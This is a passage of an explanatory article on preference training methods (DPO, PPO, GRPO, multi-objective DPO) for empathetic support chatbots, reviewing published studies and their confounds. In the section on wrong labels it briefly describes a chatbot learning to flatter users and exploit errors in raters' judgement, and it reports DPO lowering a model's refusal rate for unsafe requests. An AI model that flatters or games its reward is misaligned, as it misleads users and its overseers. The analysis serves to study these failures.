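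DPO also varies the strength of each update, whereas SFT pushes the preferred reply up equally hard however clearly it already beats the rejected one. DPO multiplies each update by the probability, based on the chatbot's implied scores, that the rejected reply is better. This probability is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.27 once the preferred reply's score leads by 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

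### Why the preferred reply can become less likely

In the table's last state, the DPO loss is at its lowest, but the chatbot is only about a seventh as likely to write the preferred reply as it was before training. The loss depends on how probable the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one, so the loss can fall while both replies become less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

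The lost probability has to go to other replies. Razin and colleagues studied where it goes by training small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They attribute this to the similar internal representations of "No" and "Never". Raising one and lowering the other mostly cancels out what the two words share, including the negative meaning, and the remaining update can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

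Preference pairs for supportive chatbots may often carry this risk, since two gentle replies can differ by only a few words. The displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good replies, such as from "must hurt" to "must sting". *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model even though preferred and rejected replies both became less probable. But when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall in probability on test data, so the effect isn't limited to the training pairs.

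A common remedy is to add an SFT term:

total loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss on the preferred reply

The reason, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that a model may learn to tell good replies from bad ones without learning to write the good ones. Pang and colleagues divide the SFT loss by the length of the reply and set α to 1. For the 17-word question, the total loss is then 1.84 in the table's second state and 2.10 in the last, so training now favours the second state, where the preferred reply becomes more probable.

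Ye and colleagues added an SFT term to stabilise DPO training for emotional support, with α set to 1 and β to 0.1. Their formula does not divide by length. If their code follows this formula, the SFT term pushes the preferred reply up with a strength of 1, against at most 0.1 from the DPO term, so most of the training is SFT. Their code may instead average over words, as Pang and colleagues do, but even then a gain from the combined loss cannot be credited to comparisons alone. The SFT term is also not always the best remedy. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, removing pairs with very similar internal representations worked better.

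Several other methods change the loss in different ways:

- IPO sets a target for the gap between the two log-probability ratios, so training stops widening the gap once it reaches the target.
- KTO doesn't need pairs. As *InstructionCP* (2024) explains, it uses only a label of desirable or undesirable for each reply, which could come from a user's thumbs up or down.
- SimPO drops the reference model and compares the replies' average log probability per word, with a minimum margin for the preferred reply.
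- ORPO also drops the reference model, and adds a penalty to the SFT loss when the odds of the preferred reply are not well above those of the rejected one.

There is also a multi-objective form of DPO for balancing empathy against other goals, such as safety.

### Following a PPO or GRPO training run

After training a separate reward model, developers can use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the chatbot's replies. The chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the words in replies that score higher than expected.

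Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. For a chatbot, it involves four models: the chatbot, the frozen reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts, from the words so far, what reward a reply will earn. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The chatbot writes replies to a batch of messages.
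2. The reward model scores each finished reply, and the training program subtracts a KL penalty at every word.
3. The program compares the reward with the value model's predictions to calculate each word's advantage, which is roughly how much better the reply turned out than expected.
4. The program makes words with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, often in several passes over the same replies. It also improves the value model's predictions.
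5. The updated chatbot writes new replies, and the next round begins.

In step 4, PPO maximises the following quantity, averaged over all the words:

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

A is the word's advantage. The ratio ρ is the word's current probability divided by its probability when the chatbot wrote the reply. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is typically 0.2. Suppose "hurt" has an advantage of 0.5 and its probability has risen from 10% to 13%. The ratio is 1.3, but PPO uses 1.2, so raising the probability further does not increase the objective until the next round. If the advantage were −0.5, PPO would use the full 1.3, so training would still push the probability back down. In addition to this limit on the change in each round, the KL penalty limits the total drift from the reference model.

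In the reinforcement learning for InstructGPT, OpenAI scored each reply on its own and ended the episode there. A supportive chatbot trained this way gets no reward for asking a question that leads the user to open up two messages later.

The value model is usually about as large as the chatbot, so PPO needs a lot of memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on DeepSeek's maths model, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value model. In GRPO, the chatbot writes a group of replies to the same message. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every word in the reply gets that advantage. The update uses the same clipping as PPO and includes the KL penalty directly in the loss.

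Suppose four replies to the nursing student score 1.2, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.6. The scores have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.70, so the replies' advantages are 1.42, 0.43, −0.71 and −1.14. Training makes the first two replies more probable and the last two less probable.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn tiny score differences into large advantages. Scores of 1.20, 1.19, 1.18 and 1.17 give advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, almost as large as before. With a reward model for empathy, differences that small may be meaningless, but GRPO would still train on them.

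*DeepSeekMath* used 64 replies per question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO usually needs many replies because it compares each one only with the others in its group. Some maths projects now leave out the KL penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), where a rule-based program checked the answers. Leaving it out is riskier for supportive chatbots, because no such program can check whether a reply is supportive, and a learned reward model becomes less reliable as the chatbot drifts.

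### Offline and online data

Standard DPO is offline, meaning developers collect all the pairs before training starts. The replies may come from other models. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) built counselling pairs using a pool of 20 language models. Offline training is cheaper and more stable, but as the chatbot changes, more of the pairs compare replies it would no longer write. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO gets no preference signal for a reply that never appears in the pairs. Offline pairs are therefore unlikely to correct a new bad habit that the chatbot develops during training.

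PPO and GRPO are online methods, meaning the chatbot writes new replies throughout training. They need a way to score these replies during training, usually a reward model or an LLM judge. Developers can then train on prompts that no human has labelled. OpenAI used 31,000 such prompts for InstructGPT's PPO stage.

DPO can use online data too. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes online DPO, in which the current model generates new pairs of replies during training and a reward model ranks the two replies in each pair. Zhang, Eack and Chen also tried an iterative version. In each iteration, their chatbot generated eight replies to each client message, and the replies with the highest and lowest rewards became a new pair.

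Ye and colleagues' method is also iterative. Their chatbot writes a reply, reflects on the user's personality, emotions and situation, and then revises the reply. After some filtering, the method labels the revision as preferred and the original as rejected, without a judge choosing between them. The labels therefore depend on the assumption that revising a reply improves it.

Repeated rounds of training can also weaken the limit on drift from the original SFT model. Pang and colleagues used each round's model as the reference model for the next. The penalty then limits how far the chatbot moves in each round, but not its total drift over several rounds.

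### What comparisons can teach, and the problem of wrong labels

Comparisons can correct habits that examples of good replies don't address. Ye and colleagues found that SFT chatbots often used openings such as "It sounds like..." and "I'm sorry to hear that...". Each opening is reasonable by itself, so training on good replies does not discourage it. Training on pairs where the stock opening is rejected for a more specific one makes the habit less likely, and online pairs can keep targeting whatever habits the chatbot has at the time.

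Comparisons also let people teach a model to give responses they could not write themselves. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that models trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A volunteer who would have sent the study plan may still recognise that the question is the better reply.

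None of these methods can correct a mistake that the raters share. Random labelling errors mostly weaken the signal, while consistent errors change what the chatbot learns. Suppose raters usually prefer "You're brilliant, that exam was obviously unfair" to the question about the student's parents. SFT on the preferred replies will teach the chatbot to flatter, and DPO will also teach it to ask such questions less often. With a reward model and PPO, the chatbot may find flattery that scores higher than any reply the raters saw. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a model can learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

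Such errors are likely when raters know little about the user. OpenAI's labellers mostly judged replies to prompts that other people had written, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the labellers may have misread what those people wanted. A rater who sees only the nursing student's message doesn't know whether the exam was unfair. Collecting more labels from raters with the same limited information wouldn't correct the mistake, because the reward model would just learn to predict it more accurately.

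## Does training on pairs of replies beat training on good replies alone?

In most published comparisons, researchers fine-tune a model on good replies, then train a copy further with DPO. The copy usually scores higher, but it has also had more training, and often more good replies to learn from. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the preferred replies limits what DPO can achieve, while the choice of rejected replies often matters less.

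A fair test would give both versions the same good replies and the same amount of training. It would also use preferred and rejected replies of similar length, because judges tend to favour longer ones. No published study of supportive chatbots seems to meet all these conditions, though some from 2026 come close.

### Pairing each reply with its emotional opposite

*EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison. Its pairs come from EmpatheticDialogues, where every conversation has an emotion label. The preferred reply is what the human listener said. The rejected reply is what another listener said in a conversation about the opposite emotion on the psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel, which places joy opposite sadness. For a sad message about a failed exam, the rejected reply might be "Wow, you must be over the moon!"

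This method needs no raters, but the rejected reply usually has the wrong topic as well as the wrong emotion. "Congratulations on the puppy!" would be a bad reply to the nursing student even in a sympathetic tone, because the student never mentioned a puppy. A model could learn to avoid such replies without learning much about feelings.

Sotolar and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, for one pass through the human dialogues. They then trained it with DPO for three more passes, drawing new rejected replies each time. They scored replies on the three EPITOME dimensions and calculated how far the model's scores were from those of the human listeners. Lower numbers in the table mean the model's scores were closer to the human ones.

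| Version | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.120 | 0.603 | 1.441 | 1.055 |
| Untrained, limited to short replies | 1.090 | 0.613 | 0.660 | 0.786 |
| SFT | 0.945 | 0.726 | 0.647 | 0.773 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.588 | 0.796 | 0.720 | 0.701 |

DPO reduced the mean distance from the human listeners from 0.773 to 0.701, but the whole improvement came from emotional reactions. The model moved further from the listeners on interpretations and explorations. This fits how the pairs were built, since they contrast emotional tone and don't specifically train the model to ask questions. Limiting the untrained model to short replies (second row) brought it almost as close to the humans as SFT did.

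Raters with a background in psychology or social work then scored 135 examples on four aspects of empathy. They rated the untrained model highest overall, and the human replies below the generated ones. The distance measure is therefore a poor guide to quality here, because a model scores well on it by imitating the human replies.

Length probably explains much of the untrained model's lead. Its replies averaged 152 characters, against 63 for the DPO version and 65 for the human listeners. Raters scored the DPO version as high as or higher than the short-reply version of the untrained model, which averaged 75 characters, in most respects. They also tended to favour DPO over SFT, most consistently for naturalness. Some of the extra length may have been useful, because a 152-character reply can acknowledge a feeling and also ask about it, which is hard to do in 63 characters.

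DPO had a clearer effect on stock openings. Across 2,540 test conversations, the untrained model began its replies with 31 different words, the SFT version with 48, the DPO version with 256 and the human listeners with 370. This supports the idea that training on pairs can reduce repetitive openings that remain after training on good replies alone, although the three extra passes of training may have contributed.

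*Empathetic Response in Audio-Visual Conversations Using Emotion Preference Optimization and MambaCompressor* (Kim, Park and Ro, 2024) avoids the problem of unrelated topics. The researchers had their language model write seven replies to the same message, each assuming that the speaker felt a different emotion. As the rejected reply, they used the one whose emotional content was least like that of the reference reply. On a dataset of filmed conversations, their system scored 0.459 for emotion, against 0.404 for the same language model with ordinary fine-tuning. But the system also used the speaker's face and voice and had a separate memory component, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the pairs contributed.

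### Searching for better and worse strategies

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, wanted pairs that would teach a model which support strategy to use at each point in a conversation. They started with 100 dialogues from ExTES and used Monte Carlo tree search to explore other ways each conversation could have gone.

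The nursing student's first message would be the root of a tree. Each branch is a reply that uses one of eight strategies, followed by the student's answer, from which further branches grow. GPT-4o-mini plays the student and the supporter, rates the strategies and judges the replies. The search repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** The program moves down the tree, at each turn taking the branch with the highest value of Q + P × √N_parent / (N + 1). Q is the branch's average reward so far, P is its strategy's rating converted to a probability, N is the number of times the program has visited the branch, and N_parent is the same count for the turn above.
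2. **Expansion.** GPT-4o-mini rates the strategies available for the next reply, and the program adds a branch for each. When the program reaches an untried branch, GPT-4o-mini writes the supporter's reply and the student's answer.
3. **Simulation.** The conversation continues for several turns, always with the highest-rated strategy, and the judge scores each of the supporter's replies.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program averages these scores and uses the result to update Q for every reply that led there.

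The selection formula balances branches that have scored well against those with few visits. Suppose the program has visited the student's message 16 times. A question with a Q of 0.6, a P of 0.3 and 11 visits gets a value of 0.70. An untried suggestion with a P of 0.2 gets 0.80, so the program tries the suggestion next, even though the question has scored well.

The simulation covers later turns, so training can reward a question for what the student reveals afterwards. InstructGPT's training could not do this. But the simulated student is also GPT-4o-mini, and may open up more readily than a real person would.

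The judge scores each reply from 0 to 4 for empathy (E), information (I), similarity to a human (H) and strategy (S), and the reward is (E + I + H + 7S)/10 − 3. Zhao and colleagues count a reply as good if its average reward is above 0.5. Strategy has so much weight that a reply with 4 for strategy and 3 for everything else passes with 0.7, while a reply with 3 for strategy and 4 for everything else earns only 0.3 and could end up among the rejected replies.

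The finished dataset, ESC-Pro, has 423 dialogues, with 3,113 preferred and 8,157 rejected replies. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs and largely agreed with the labels on strategy, choosing the reply labelled as preferred in 61% of cases and the rejected one in 15%. On empathy, they chose the preferred reply in 46% of cases and the rejected one in 33%, so in a third of these pairs DPO trained the model away from the reply they found more empathetic.

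### What the search gained

Zhao and colleagues called DPO training on these pairs Chain-of-Strategy Optimization (CSO). They compared it with SFT on a subset of ESC-Pro, using three open models. They trained each model both in full and with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added parameters. F1 again measures strategy accuracy.

| Model and training | F1, SFT | F1, CSO | Bias, untrained | Bias, SFT | Bias, CSO |
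|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, LoRA | 31.25 | 34.51 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, full | 30.28 | 33.11 | 1.18 | 2.65 | 1.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 21.54 | 23.16 | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 21.73 | 28.78 | 2.47 | 2.34 | 1.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 31.40 | 35.77 | 1.33 | 1.55 | 1.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full | 32.52 | 35.61 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.54 |

CSO was more accurate than SFT in all six settings and less biased in five. The exception was Gemma with full training, where the bias score was 1.54 with CSO, compared with 1.29 with SFT and 1.33 for the untrained model.

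On LLaMA, bias fell from 2.65 with SFT to 1.11 with CSO, but 2.65 is the highest score the measure can give. With eight preference values that average 1, the standard deviation peaks at √7, or 2.65, when one value is 8 and the rest are 0. The SFT model must still have used more than one strategy, because using only one would have limited its F1 to 12.5. It probably always chose a particular strategy when the reference did, and sometimes used it in place of others. Every mismatch involving that strategy would then favour it, which would push its calculated preference to the maximum. Compared with the untrained LLaMA, CSO reduced bias only from 1.18 to 1.11. Its main benefit on this model was improving accuracy without the extra bias that SFT introduced.

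People also preferred the CSO replies. Three evaluators compared 100 samples and judged the CSO reply more acceptable in 68% of cases and the SFT reply in 20%. For sensitivity to the user's emotions, the figures were 61% and 22%. Agreement between the evaluators was fairly good for this field, with kappa between 0.55 and 0.65. These results are among the strongest evidence that preference training can improve supportive replies, because the judges were human and the advantage was large.

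To test whether the search mattered, Zhao and colleagues also ran DPO using replies written for a randomly chosen strategy as the rejected ones. On LLaMA with LoRA, F1 fell to 31.79, barely above SFT, and bias returned to 2.65. On Gemma, F1 fell to 29.86, below SFT. Only Qwen kept most of its gain, with an F1 of 22.89. DPO alone was therefore not enough on two of the three models, which seems to conflict with the argument that rejected replies often matter little. But a random strategy may suit the conversation as well as the preferred one does. Rejecting a good question because the preferred reply offered reassurance would then teach the model to favour reassurance where both were equally suitable.

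Pairing replies may matter less than including bad ones. Zhao and colleagues also split the pairs and trained with KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. KTO beat SFT on F1 and bias in all six settings. When they trained Gemma in full, KTO reached an F1 of 39.73 and a bias of 0.81, far better than DPO. SimPO, which uses pairs, had a lower F1 than SFT when they trained LLaMA or Gemma in full. Developers with labelled bad replies might therefore get much of the benefit without matching each one to a good reply.

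### Why CSO's data-volume experiment leaves the scaling question open

Zhao and colleagues trained CSO with 100, 200, 300, 400 and all 423 dialogues. Performance generally rose with more dialogues, and CSO overtook SFT with only 200 to 300. They took this as evidence that preference data is efficient.

But SFT appears in their graph as a fixed line because they trained it on only one amount of data. The graph shows that CSO improves with more preference data, but SFT might also have improved with more dialogues. We can't tell from one SFT result whether the gap between the methods would have grown or closed.

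CSO also had more training data than the number of dialogues suggests. Each dialogue in ESC-Pro supplies, on average, about 7 preferred and 19 rejected replies, so a model trained on both gets more than three times as many replies as one trained only on the preferred ones. But all 423 dialogues came from the same 100 conversations, so adding more of them mostly adds different ways to handle the same problems. If a chatbot has to handle new problems, 300 new conversations with good replies might improve it more.

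To settle the question, researchers would have to train with both methods on increasing amounts of data and compare the results at each size. They could match the number of replies each method uses or the cost of producing them. Matching the cost would be more useful to a developer with a fixed budget.

### Choosing a strategy separately from writing the reply

In *DecoupledESC*, Zhang and colleagues argued that pairs like those in ESC-Pro mix up the choice of strategy with how well the reply carries it out. A reply can use the right strategy badly, such as the unkind question "Why do you keep failing?" It can also use the wrong strategy well, such as a warm, tactful suggestion made before the student is ready for one. If a pair rejects the whole reply, the model may learn to avoid questions in the first case and tactful wording in the second.

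If the model names its strategy before writing the reply, and both replies in a pair are questions, the strategy label has the same log-probability ratio in both and cancels out of the DPO loss. Training on that pair can make the model ask more kindly, but gives no direct signal about whether to ask. If a tactful suggestion is rejected because it uses the wrong strategy, DPO lowers the probability of its wording along with that of its label.

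Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two models, one to choose the strategy and one to write the reply. They began with SFT on ESConv and had the fine-tuned models answer the conversations again. Another language model, guided by examples from three psychologists, then looked for errors in the answers:

- A badly chosen strategy became the rejected half of a pair for the strategy model, with the human supporter's strategy as the preferred half. This produced 21,370 pairs.
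- A reply that lacked empathy, moved on from the user's feelings too early or relied on stock phrases became a rejected reply for the writing model. The human supporter's reply was the preferred one. This produced 11,887 pairs.

SFT had already used the human supporters' replies. DPO reused some of them and added examples of the model's own mistakes, but no better replies. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4.1-mini scored empathy and helpfulness on five-point scales.

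| Version | Strategy F1 | Bias | Empathy | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.09 | 1.03 | 2.36 | 1.76 |
| One model, SFT | 19.97 | 0.26 | 2.22 | 2.06 |
| One model, DPO | 19.89 | 0.28 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| Two models, SFT | 21.36 | 0.23 | 2.39 | 1.95 |
| Two models, DPO | 22.94 | 0.15 | 2.64 | 2.17 |

DPO improved the judge's scores with either one model or two, but it improved the choice of strategy only with two. Splitting the task between two models raised F1 from 19.97 to 21.36 before any preference training. That was slightly less than half of the total gain in F1 from one-model SFT to two-model DPO.

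Training a single model on carefully chosen pairs would have achieved much of this improvement. When Zhang and colleagues used only pairs where the rejected reply had both the wrong strategy and poor wording, a single model's F1 rose to 21.76 on Llama. On Qwen2.5-7B it reached 21.69, close to the 21.77 that two models achieved with DPO. Splitting the task reduced bias further, but careful selection of pairs may be enough for developers who don't want to run two models.

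Three licensed psychology experts preferred the two-model DPO version to the one-model DPO version on fluency, professionalism, empathy and helpfulness. This supports using two models but provides little evidence that DPO beats SFT, a finding that depends on the LLM judge. The same judge scored the untrained Llama at 4.35 for fluency and 3.21 for professionalism, compared with 3.81 and 2.73 for the best trained version. As in *EmPO*, imitating short human replies seems to have made a capable model's replies worse. Even the best trained version made at least one of the listed errors in 73% of its replies, only about 7 percentage points less than the SFT models.

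### What happens when both methods use the same good replies

*Rolling With Resistance* (2026) includes one of the closest matches so far. It studies motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people find their own reasons to change. If the student said, "There's no point resitting," a counsellor could give in ("Then maybe let it go") or confront ("You'll regret it if you quit now"). A good reply avoids both, perhaps by asking what drew the student to nursing.

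The experiment trained Qwen3-8B either with SFT on the chosen replies alone or with DPO on pairs of replies. Each version was then compared with the untrained model on persistence with the conversation's goal and attunement to the person. A win rate of 0.50 means no difference from the untrained model.

| Version | Persistence | Attunement | 95% interval for attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen replies | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.44 to 0.60 |
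| DPO, rejecting replies that give in | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| DPO, rejecting both kinds | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.65 |
| Instruction only, no training | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.87 |

DPO did at least as well as SFT on both persistence and attunement, though the intervals for attunement overlap. When the rejected replies were ones that gave in, DPO kept the model persistent, but when they were confrontational, it made the model more attuned and less persistent. SFT doesn't offer this control because it trains only on the chosen replies. But an instruction in the prompt raised attunement far more than any of the training did, so a developer who wanted only attunement might not need preference data.

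Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, found almost no benefit from DPO. They collected 4,455 Reddit posts from people seeking mental health support and had GPT-4.1 combine the comments on each post into one preferred reply. GPT-4.1 also wrote a deliberately poor reply, for example one that dismissed the poster's feelings or was cheerful at the wrong moment. They trained three small models on these data with SFT, then with DPO, and measured the share of each model's recommendations that matched the community's advice on similar posts.

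| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| MediPhi | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

DPO moved Gemma and MediPhi slightly further from the tone of the preferred replies. On posts about trauma and abuse, the match between Gemma's topics and those of the preferred replies also fell 32.5% from the untrained model's level after DPO, compared with 3.4% after SFT alone.

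One possible reason is that the rejected replies were too easy to recognise. A fine-tuned model was already unlikely to tell the nursing student to stop complaining. DPO can reduce its loss by making such replies even less likely, without improving the ones the model would write. The measures also favour SFT because they score similarity to the preferred replies, which SFT trains for. If DPO made the models less dismissive, a count of matching recommendations would probably not show it.

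Rejected replies may be more useful when they come from the model itself. In *StageWell* (2026), Wang, Lin and colleagues used 12,445 Chinese training examples to teach four models a six-stage support process, from building trust to summarising next steps. They then corrected flawed replies from the fine-tuned models, which gave them 1,849 pairs of flawed and corrected replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same message at the same stage of the conversation, so they differ mostly in the correction.

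An LLM judge scored reply quality from 1 to 5. The average across the four models rose from 2.670 before training to 3.821 after SFT, then to 3.993 after DPO. DPO improved all four models, but SFT accounted for 87% of the total gain. DPO hardly changed how often a reply suited its stage (64.6% before, 66.0% after) or the share of conversations with a critical failure (4.0% before, 3.5% after), which SFT had already reduced from 20.2%.

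Even the small gain in quality may not come from the comparisons. The SFT version never trained on the 1,849 corrected replies. The judge also applied the same criteria that Wang and colleagues had used to find and correct the flaws. They chose the DPO checkpoint partly by its evaluation score, without separate validation data, which could slightly favour DPO. Training another SFT version on the corrected replies would have shown whether the model needed training on the flawed ones too.

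Flawed examples do seem to have been essential in a related problem. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes attempts to stop Google's Gemma models from expressing their own distress, for example while working on number problems. SFT on calm replies failed to reduce the distressed language, and one version slightly increased it. DPO reduced it without harming scores on a test of emotional understanding. Expressing distress is different from supporting a distressed user, but the result suggests that DPO is most useful for removing a specific habit the model already has.

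### The missing baseline: training on the model's own best replies

None of these studies compared DPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the fairest baseline because it can use the same candidate replies and the same judge.

The nearest evidence comes from chemistry. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compares DPO alone with rejection-sampling fine-tuning followed by DPO. An 8-billion-parameter model that started at 31.0 reached 37.1 with DPO alone and 42.8 with both stages. The number of pairs was nearly the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference. A 27-billion-parameter model that already scored 79.0 reached 78.8 with DPO alone and 79.6 with both stages.

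On the smaller model, each method contributed something the other didn't. A supportive chatbot might not benefit in the same way, because chemistry answers are usually right or wrong, while a judge comparing supportive replies may pick the longest or most flattering one.

### How much of the gain is length?

In several of these datasets, the preferred replies are longer than the rejected ones. They are about 27% longer in ESC-Pro and 49% longer in *DecoupledESC*, where they average 125 characters and the rejected replies 84. Every reply ends with a marker that the model has to predict, so if rejected replies tend to end sooner, DPO makes early endings less likely. The model can then learn to write more, whether or not the extra words help.

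Reply length is unlikely to explain CSO's gains in accuracy, because strategy F1 depends only on the chosen strategy. But it may have contributed to CSO's 68% to 20% win with human evaluators. Sotolar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated longer text as better, and they couldn't remove this effect from their own survey.

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) show how much longer replies can get during preference training. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on popular comments from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit community for people with suicidal thoughts. They then ran DPO on 4,390 pairs based mainly on votes, followed by a second round on 675 pairs based on crowdworkers' ratings. The model's replies averaged 239 words after the first round and 331 after the second, compared with 155 for GPT-5-nano.

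Raters gave the first DPO version 4.36 out of 5 for empathy, against 2.93 for the original Reddit comments. Length can't fully explain the gap, because GPT-5-nano's replies scored 4.27 and were shorter than the comments, which averaged 215 words. But the human evaluation didn't include a version trained only with SFT, so we can't tell from it what either round of DPO added. A reply of 331 words may also be too long for someone in crisis to take in.

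*StageWell* protects best against this problem. Its preferred replies average 44 characters and its rejected ones 46, so the pairs did not favour longer replies. DPO produced a real but small gain there of 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Developers can also follow *EmPO* and include a version of the untrained model that writes replies of similar length, or use a loss such as SimPO that averages over words.

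### What each study held equal

Preference training usually improves on SFT, but the gain tends to be small or absent when both methods use the same good replies or when the two replies in each pair are similar in length. It most clearly improves the choice of strategy and reduces specific habits such as stock openings. Human judges' strongest preference was for CSO over SFT, but that comparison did not control for reply length or the amount of training data.

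| Study | Effect of preference training | What was equal | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotolar and colleagues, *EmPO* | Closer to human empathy levels overall, but only through emotional reactions | Starting model, source of the good replies | Three extra passes of training; topic of the rejected replies |
| Kim, Park and Ro | Higher emotion scores | Language model, training dialogues | Added audio, video and memory components |
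| Zhao and colleagues, CSO | Better strategy choice; 68% to 20% on acceptance | Starting models, source dataset | Number of replies; preferred replies 27% longer |
| Zhang and colleagues, *DecoupledESC* | Better strategy choice and empathy with two models, mixed with one | Starting models, source of the good replies | Extra training; preferred replies 49% longer |
| *Rolling With Resistance* | Probably more attunement, depending on the rejected replies | Starting model, good replies | One SFT run against three pooled runs for the best DPO version |
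| Chandra and colleagues | Almost none | Starting models, good replies | Extra training with DPO |
| Wang and colleagues, *StageWell* | Small gain in quality | Starting models; length and conversation stage within each pair | 1,849 new good replies; extra training |

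## What does training for empathy cost in safety, information and fit to the person?

A chatbot that learns to sound more empathetic could become more likely to miss a danger, leave out facts the user needs, or comfort everyone in the same way, and an empathy score doesn't measure these failures. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, measured safety alongside empathy. They also included the baseline that the other studies of supportive chatbots lack, a model fine-tuned on the best of its own replies.

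### From a patient survey to preference pairs

Beikzadeh and colleagues surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the past two years, 124 of them UCLA students and 211 recruited through the online research platform Prolific. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of respondents. But average importance ratings for the survey's five qualities ranged only from 4.16 to 4.35 out of 5, so respondents cared almost as much about active listening, trust and rapport, autonomy, and help in finding their own motivation to change. The researchers added safety, which was not one of the five, because they considered it essential whatever patients preferred.

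They then turned 150 respondents into personas, 100 for training and 50 for testing. Each persona is a written profile of one respondent's age group, gender, ethnicity, diagnoses, views on AI and ratings of the five qualities. GPT-5 judged replies while playing these personas.

The messages were Reddit posts from Sharma and colleagues' EPITOME dataset, with 2,379 for training and 600 for testing. Mistral-7B, an open model, wrote five replies to each training post. For each quality, GPT-5 ranked the five replies 50 times, each time as a different persona. A reply earned 10 points for first place, 5 for second, 0 for third, −5 for fourth and −10 for last. The replies with the highest and lowest totals became the preference pair for that quality.

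Adding up the points hides disagreement between personas. The paper's title refers to personalised psychotherapy, but each training run produces one chatbot that treats all users alike.

### The safety margin in multi-objective DPO

Ordinary DPO on the empathy pairs would ignore safety. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extended it to several goals at once. Their method, multi-objective DPO, trains on the preference pairs for one goal and uses reward models for the others. With two goals, it aims to maximise a weighted sum, subject to the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model:

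combined reward = w × empathy + (1 − w) × safety

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. As in ordinary DPO, the best chatbot's log-probability ratio, multiplied by β, equals the combined reward apart from a term that is the same for both replies. But the raters compared the replies on empathy alone. Zhou and colleagues therefore subtract the safety part and divide by w, which leaves the empathy reward, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry model:

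loss = −log σ((β/w) × G − ((1 − w)/w) × [s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻)])

Here G is the log-probability ratio of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one, and s is the safety reward model's score. The second term, which contains the safety scores, is the margin. If w is 1, the margin disappears and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Suppose the nursing student adds that they have been taking a parent's sleeping pills. The reply preferred for empathy is "You sound worn out. No wonder you want one quiet night." The rejected reply is "Those pills could be dangerous for you. Please ring a pharmacist today." The safety model scores the preferred reply 0.2 and the rejected one 1.2, a difference of 1.0. With w at 0.5, as in Beikzadeh and colleagues' experiment, and β at 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.2G + 1.0).

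At the start of training G is 0, and this loss already predicts a 73% preference for the warm reply. The training push is proportional to the remaining 27%, about half what it would be if the replies were equally safe. The table shows how the margin changes the outcome if 82% of raters find the warm reply more empathetic.

| Safety of the preferred reply, compared with the rejected one | Predicted preference at the start | Value of G with the lowest average loss |
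|---|---|---|
| 1.0 higher | 27% | 12.5 |
| Equal | 50% | 7.5 |
| 1.0 lower | 73% | 2.5 |
| 2.0 lower | 88% | −2.5 |

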